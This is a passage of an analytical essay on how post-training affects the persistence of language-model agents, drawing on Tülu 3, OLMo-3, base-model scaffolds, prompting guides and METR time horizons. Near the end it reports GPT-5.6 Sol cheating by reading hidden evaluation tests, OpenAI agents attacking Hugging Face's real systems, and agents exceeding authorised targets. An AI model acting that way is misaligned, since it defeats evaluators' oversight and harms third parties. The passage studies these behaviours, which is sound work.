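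The name RLVR is also only partly accurate for this stage, because about a fifth of its prompts were general chat, where a language model judged the quality of the replies. Automatic checks alone therefore cannot account for the decline. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* suggests that these checks give a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, which is plausible for the mathematics and code. It also mentions limits on how far the model can move from a reference model as a possible explanation, but Ettinger and colleagues had removed the KL penalty, which imposes such a limit.

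### Habits that survive later training in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 also has public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Murray and colleagues used them to find out what happens to habits that a model picks up by accident. They took a set of prompts, added a feature that set off the habit, and measured how much more often the habit appeared than with the original prompts. They report three examples from the 8B version:

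- giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- supplying code without any introduction when the prompt contains the words "Write a Python function"
- using a particular style of mathematical solution when a question has an elaborate framing

Murray and colleagues found that the habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker through DPO and RLVR, with "no clear pattern", but generally did not disappear.

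In other experiments, the researchers showed that SFT examples can cause such habits. About 250 of Tülu 3's examples correct a false premise in a question, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. After training on them, the model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. New models trained with fewer of these corrections, or with added examples that accept true claims, denied fewer true claims.

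RLVR on mathematics did not remove one habit that led to wrong answers, even though it rewards only correct ones. Tülu 3 had learned from a collection of mathematics examples to write code for sympy, a program that does algebra, when a question contained LaTeX, the markup that mathematicians use for formulas. It had no access to sympy, so it made up the results. Adding LaTeX to other questions increased its use of sympy by 50 per cent and lowered its accuracy. The habit may have survived because it led to too few wrong answers during training for the reward to correct it.

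These are habits of style and method, so they are not direct evidence about intent or persistence. Tülu 3's preference data also relied on a language model as the judge, so it is another test of preference training without human raters. But within a single model, the same DPO and RLVR runs affected different habits differently, which is evidence against the idea that each kind of training pushes all behaviour in its own fixed direction.

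### What a claim about RLHF has to specify

The checkpoint results fit the reweighting formula, under which RLHF has no single effect on agency. Whether RLHF makes a model less agentic therefore depends on the trait in question, the checkpoint the training started from, and who or what chose the preferred replies. The length of training also matters. At step 450 of OLMo-3's RLVR, the measured rate was still above the SFT level, but at step 800 it was slightly below.

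An experiment could isolate the effect of human preferences by training four copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same pairs of replies. The first copy would learn from the raters' real choices, the second from those choices reversed, and the third from choices assigned at random. The fourth would learn to imitate the preferred replies. If persistence fell in the first copy and rose in the second, the raters' preferences would be responsible. If it fell by the same amount in the first three, the likely cause would be the additional training itself. If the fourth copy changed as much as the first, imitation would be enough to produce the effect, and there would be no reason to single out RLHF or DPO.

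The order of the stages may matter too, because RLVR in OLMo-3 began with a model that DPO had already changed. Ettinger and colleagues also released the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. Testing those models and their base model on the same 76 tasks would show whether the rate falls under reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first.

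## Persistence on long tasks before and after post-training

The OLMo-3 tasks did not test persistence, which can be observed only when a model can act, fail and act again. If post-training removes persistence, a base model on a long task should keep trying where its post-trained version gives up. If post-training creates persistence, the base model should barely start the task. Post-training could also make existing persistence more reliable, in which case both versions should keep trying some of the time, but the post-trained one more consistently.

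Researchers have rarely compared persistence on long tasks before and after post-training, because most agent scaffolds depend on a chat template that base models have not been trained to use. A scaffold is the program that carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results.

### Base models at work on software repairs

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang et al., 2026) introduces ASAP, a scaffold for base models, and tests it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs reported on GitHub. The model receives the code and a description of each bug, and automatic tests check whether its changes fix the bug without breaking anything else.

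A base model continues text, so ASAP presents the job as a half-written log. The log opens with three steps that a different, instruction-tuned model took on the same fault, such as looking through the relevant files. These steps do not reveal the fix. The base model then writes a thought and a command, and ASAP runs the command and adds the output to the log. This repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model tries to submit its work before changing any code, ASAP rejects the submission once and adds a hint to edit something first. If the model keeps repeating one command, ASAP suggests once that it try a different approach. A second lapse of either kind ends the run.

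The borrowed steps made a large difference. Qin and colleagues tested two base models on a sample of 100 faults. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 24 per cent without the steps and 33 per cent with them, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 went from 28 to 42 per cent. The format of the log mattered even more. When it was written in JSON, a strict data format, Qwen fixed only 4 per cent and MiMo 15 per cent. A test that used only JSON might have led a researcher to conclude that Qwen's base model could barely act as an agent.

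The next table compares the two base models with their post-trained versions on the full benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| | Qwen base | Qwen post-trained | MiMo base | MiMo post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a valid edit to the code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made another valid edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
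| Submitted the work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |
| Fixed the fault | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |

Both base models edited and tested code in most runs, so neither needed post-training to start acting as an agent. The base and post-trained versions differed more later in the task. After a failed test, the base models made another valid edit about 30 per cent of the time, and the post-trained versions about 60 per cent. This is the table's closest measure of persistence, and it was higher after post-training, contrary to the suppression claim.

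Some of that increase may reflect better editing skill rather than more persistence. The row counts only *valid* edits, so a base model that tried again but made an invalid edit would look as if it had stopped. The row also doesn't show how many times a model tried, or whether its later attempts responded to earlier errors.

The base models tended to stop at different stages. Qwen's usually got as far as editing and testing, but it was weak at recovering from failures, refining its fix and finishing. MiMo's more often kept reading files and searching without settling on a change. In a closer analysis of 100 faults, with three runs each, ASAP ended 8 per cent of MiMo's runs for repetition, compared with 3 per cent of Qwen's. MiMo's base model was more careful than Qwen's. When it changed the code, 63 per cent of its changes were correct, compared with 44 per cent for Qwen's.

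The base models sometimes fixed a fault without submitting their work, so their low submission rates don't mean that they gave up. Qwen's base model fixed 34.2 per cent of the faults but submitted its work in only 20.6 per cent of runs, which means that in at least 13.6 per cent of runs it fixed the fault and never submitted. Those runs make up at least two-fifths of its successes. For MiMo's base model, the share is at least 29 per cent. These models had trouble recognising that they were done, which is nearly the opposite of a lack of persistence. Measuring their persistence by run length alone would overstate it.

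Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the post-trained models ran in SWE-agent, an ordinary scaffold for chat models, while the base models ran in ASAP. This difference could distort the results in either direction. ASAP refused an early submission and gave a hint about repeated commands, and without this help the base models might have stopped sooner. On the other hand, a 30-step limit cuts off a model that is slow to finish. To estimate the effect of post-training alone, a researcher would have to run both versions in both scaffolds.

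A modern base model may also have learned persistence before post-training began. Qin and colleagues tested nine checkpoints from the pretraining of their own model. After the second of five stages, 97 per cent of the model's tool calls were valid, but it fixed only 10 per cent of the faults. In the third stage, they added records resembling agents' work to the training text and let the model read much longer passages. It then fixed 27 per cent, edited and tested more often, and fell into repetitive loops less. Because they made both changes at once, either could have caused the improvement. But if the records came from finished agents, as seems likely, the base model had picked up some of those agents' habits through text prediction.

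Four base models also received the same light supervised fine-tuning, on 70,000 examples. The two weakest improved a good deal. Gemma 4 26B, for example, went from fixing 7 per cent of faults to 19 per cent. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose only from 34 to 37 per cent, well short of the 49 per cent that its released version reached. Something in the released version's fuller training therefore helped more than the light fine-tuning did. It could have been reinforcement learning, preference training, or more and better examples.

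### One attempt and many

The figures so far mostly describe success in a single attempt. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 base models from four families with their post-trained versions, allowing up to 128 attempts at each task. Each pair took three tests of tool use, including WebShop, where a model has to find and buy a product that matches an instruction exactly.

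Oh and colleagues' scaffold for base models was simpler than ASAP. It described the available tools, explained how to call them, and cut the model off if it began to write the user's lines or invent a tool's output, but it gave no solved examples. It still raised the average success rate of eight base models on the BFCL test from 5.6 to 15.6 per cent with one attempt, and from 15.2 to 49.1 per cent with 32 attempts. On another test, ACEBench, it made almost no difference. The same scaffold generally made the post-trained models worse, so Oh and colleagues ran those in each test's standard scaffold. As in the study of software repairs, the base and post-trained versions of each model worked under different conditions.

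An example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model and its post-trained version face 100 shopping tasks. The base model has a 20 per cent chance at each of 88 tasks and no chance at the other 12. The post-trained version always completes 26 tasks, has an even chance at 30, and never completes the other 44. After k fresh attempts at each task, the expected numbers completed at least once are

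base: 88 × (1 − 0.8^k)

post-trained: 26 + 30 × (1 − 0.5^k)

| Attempts at each task | Base: succeeds at least once | Post-trained: succeeds at least once | Base: succeeds every time | Post-trained: succeeds every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 17.6 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 52.3 | 0.7 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 59.2 | 55.1 | under 0.1 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 78.6 | 56.0 | under 0.1 | 26.0 |
| 128 | 88.0 | 56.0 | under 0.1 | 26.0 |

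The post-trained version does more than twice as well as the base model on a single attempt. With five or more attempts, the base model completes more of the tasks at least once, but it doesn't complete any of them reliably.

The chances in this example are invented, but the group sizes come from the WebShop results for Gemma 4 31B. Over 128 attempts at each task, the base model completed 87.6 per cent of tasks on some attempts, 12.4 per cent on no attempts, and none on every attempt. The post-trained version completed 30 per cent on some attempts, 44 per cent on no attempts, and 26 per cent on every attempt. After about three attempts per task, the base model had completed more of the tasks at least once than the post-trained version had.

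The result depended heavily on model size. The smallest Gemma 4 base model, with about 4 billion parameters, had not overtaken its post-trained version on WebShop even after 128 attempts, and larger models in the family generally overtook theirs sooner. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models can store more ways of solving a task, so post-training has more variety to remove, while a small model gains reliability and has little variety to lose.

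To summarise the effect, they calculate how much a model benefits from retries. If pass@k is the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in k attempts, the benefit with K attempts is

S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / [(K − 1) × (1 − pass@1)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. The result lies between 0 and 1. It rises when tasks that failed at first succeed after many retries, and a task that never succeeds adds nothing. The "sharpening tax" is the base model's score minus the post-trained model's. In the invented example with five attempts, the scores are 0.28 and 0.10, so the tax is 0.18.

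At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and test. The tax can be positive even when the post-trained version completes more tasks than the base model, because a model that succeeds early has less use for retries. With three attempts in the example, the scores are 0.22 and 0.13, so the tax is positive although the post-trained version is still ahead.

Each of the 128 attempts started from the beginning, with no memory of the earlier ones, so the persistence came from the researchers restarting the model. A persistent agent continues after its own failure and can learn from it, which is what the edits after a failed test were meant to capture. Repeated attempts show how much a model can achieve if something else keeps it going. They also assume that somebody can identify the successful attempt and discard the rest, which a programmer with good tests can do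 but a shopper making real purchases can't.

The results are still evidence against the claim that post-training creates the ability to act as an agent, because the large base models completed most of the tasks at least once over repeated attempts. They also give some support to the suppression claim, because post-training made success on certain tasks nearly impossible. Gemma's share of unsolved WebShop tasks rose from 12.4 to 44.0 per cent after post-training, so on at least 31.6 per cent of the tasks, the base model sometimes succeeded and the post-trained version never did.

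"Never" here means in none of 128 attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail all 128 about 28 per cent of the time (0.99^128), so some of the missing successes may have become rare without disappearing. Fewer successes also do not necessarily mean less effort, since a model may work through the same wrong plan to the end every time.

Oh and colleagues could not say which stage of training caused the narrowing, because the developers had not disclosed their recipes. In a second experiment, they did further training themselves on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. They trained it on two puzzle games with PPO, an algorithm also common in RLHF, and rewarded it for solving the puzzles. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, success in one attempt rose from 20.7 to 46.5 per cent, while success in at least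 one of 128 attempts fell from 76.6 to 55.0 per cent. This stage used no human preferences, so RLHF is not the only kind of training that can narrow what an agent achieves.

The researchers avoided part of the loss by making the model's choices more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on those it had mastered. In Sokoban, its success rate reached 61.1 per cent with a single attempt and 69.7 per cent with 128 attempts, both higher than with ordinary PPO.

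Oh and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly changes how reliably a model solves tasks, rather than which tasks it can solve. The software repair results support this less clearly. Qwen's base model fixed 56 per cent of the faults at least once in eight attempts, compared with 49 per cent for its post-trained version in a single attempt. But MiMo's base model fixed only 59 per cent in eight attempts, compared with 74 per cent for its post-trained version in one. Doubling the attempts from one to two, two to four and four to eight added 8.8, 7.3 and 5.6 percentage points, so it's unclear whether many more attempts would close the gap. A software repair probably offers more ways to go wrong than a WebShop episode, which is limited to 30 simple actions, so reliability at each step would matter more in repairs.

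### Raising and lowering persistence by instruction

Developers can also use instructions to change how long a trained model keeps working. An agent usually ends its turn by writing a reply without calling a tool. If it does so too early, it returns the task to the user unfinished.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, written for a model released in April 2025, recommends including three reminders in prompts for agents. The one about persistence reads "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". The other two tell the model to look things up instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call. Together, the three reminders raised the model's score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified "by close to 20%". According to OpenAI, they turned the model from a "chatbot-like state" into a much more "eager" agent.

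OpenAI doesn't say whether the 20 per cent gain is relative or in percentage points. If the model's best score of 55 per cent included the reminders, its score without them would have been about 46 per cent for a relative gain, or about 35 per cent for a gain in percentage points. OpenAI also didn't report the effect of the persistence reminder by itself. It did report that getting the model to plan explicitly raised the success rate by 4 per cent, so the reminders about persistence and tools may account for most of the gain, though the separate effects may not sum to the total.

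The reminders didn't change GPT-4.1's weights, so the model must already have been capable of at least some of the persistence it lacked by default. Similarly, ChatGPT asked follow-up questions once Shaikh and colleagues told it to. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 on many examples of agents solving problems, and the reminders may have elicited behavior learned from those examples. Their effect therefore doesn't prove that persistence from the base model survived preference training.

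By the time of GPT-5, developers sometimes wanted less persistence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes ways to lower or raise the model's "agentic eagerness". To lower it, a developer can have the model reason less, limit it to two tool calls, or let it answer even if the answer might not be fully correct. To raise it, the developer can have the model reason more and instruct it never to stop or hand back to the user because of uncertainty. The same instruction tells the model to proceed on the most reasonable assumption and record it for later, rather than ask the user to confirm it.

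That instruction increases persistence partly by reducing initiative, so a developer who followed it would get an agent that works longer and asks fewer questions. Rating the agent only as "more agentic" or "less agentic" would leave out one of the two changes.

OpenAI gives no measured gain for the GPT-5 instruction, but it does describe how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, made the model more persistent. Cursor found that GPT-5 sometimes stopped to ask the user what to do next, so it told the model that users would see its edits as proposals and could reject them, and advised it to go ahead without asking. The model then carried out longer tasks with fewer interruptions. Cursor also had to soften an older instruction to be thorough when gathering information. Earlier models had needed it, but it made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks.

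OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to drop much of the step-by-step direction they wrote for earlier models, which "needed more help staying on track". The advice for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, returned to encouraging persistence. *Using GPT-6* describes Astra as better than earlier models at staying coherent during long tasks, but more likely to ask a question where they would have made an assumption. It can therefore stop when the user expected it to continue. OpenAI attributes this to designing the model to be a better collaborator, and supplies instructions that tell it to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete".

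OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* reports similar behavior in the next version, which may propose a next step and wait for approval when the user's intention is unclear. It suggests similar instructions and says a higher reasoning setting can help the model persist through the final checks on a long task.

These guides are a developer's advice to its customers, not experiments, and only the GPT-4.1 guide gives a number for instructions of this kind. Still, they describe default persistence both rising and falling between 2025 and 2026 while the models' abilities grew. Astra stopped to ask more often than its predecessor, but that does not show that it could no longer work alone.

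### Longer tasks in 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then finds a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. METR released an update on 20 November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

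A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model completes, based on how long they would take a person. It does not measure the model's willingness to continue. A model can have a long horizon without meeting an obstacle if it writes a week's worth of code in one pass, while a model that struggles with a task for days and fails gets no credit for persisting.

Suppose a task has 100 steps. An agent that makes a mistake at 1 per cent of the steps and never recovers will finish the task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). An agent that makes twice as many mistakes but recovers from half of them will finish equally often. Their horizons would be the same, but only the agent that recovers has shown any persistence. Current models probably do recover from some of their mistakes, since they have long horizons and few week-long jobs go smoothly. But we can't tell from their horizons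 how much of the improvement came from recovering and how much from making fewer mistakes.

The measurements are also becoming less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. For the update, METR added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task the models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects the stronger results in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer.

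The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that time horizons describe performance on benchmarks and greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He relies on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He says the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. If he is right, a model could do well on long, well-defined tasks and still struggle with shorter ones that have unclear goals. This dispute is about ability, and neither side has measured how often the models stop trying.

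Models can also persist in unwanted ways. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold. In some runs the model accessed hidden material, such as the tests that would judge its work, instead of solving the task as permitted. METR notes that the scaffold's prompts can influence how often this happens, so the rate doesn't reflect the model's propensities alone.

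In the most serious case, which OpenAI described in an August 2026 report, its agents pursued an evaluation task to the point of attacking the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI later used the lessons of that incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. Astra could be working just as hard within the limits, or it could be giving up sooner when a task looks impossible. The advice that Astra is more likely to stop and ask is consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to record how many *permitted* approaches each model tried before it stopped.

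These agents are not passive, which is enough to refute any claim that post-training as a whole makes models passive. But their training included more than preference feedback, so preference feedback could still make models more passive on its own. OpenAI credits Astra partly to its work on reinforcement learning, and rewards for finishing tasks could restore persistence that preference training had reduced. The comparisons of base and post-trained models also don't separate the effect of preference feedback from that of other training.

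Models with public checkpoints, such as Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, would allow a more direct test. A researcher could run the checkpoints from just before and just after preference training on the same repairs, in the same scaffold and without ASAP's hints, and count how many different fixes each one tries after a failed test. Easy faults would work best, because a model that can't write a valid edit can't show whether it would have kept trying.
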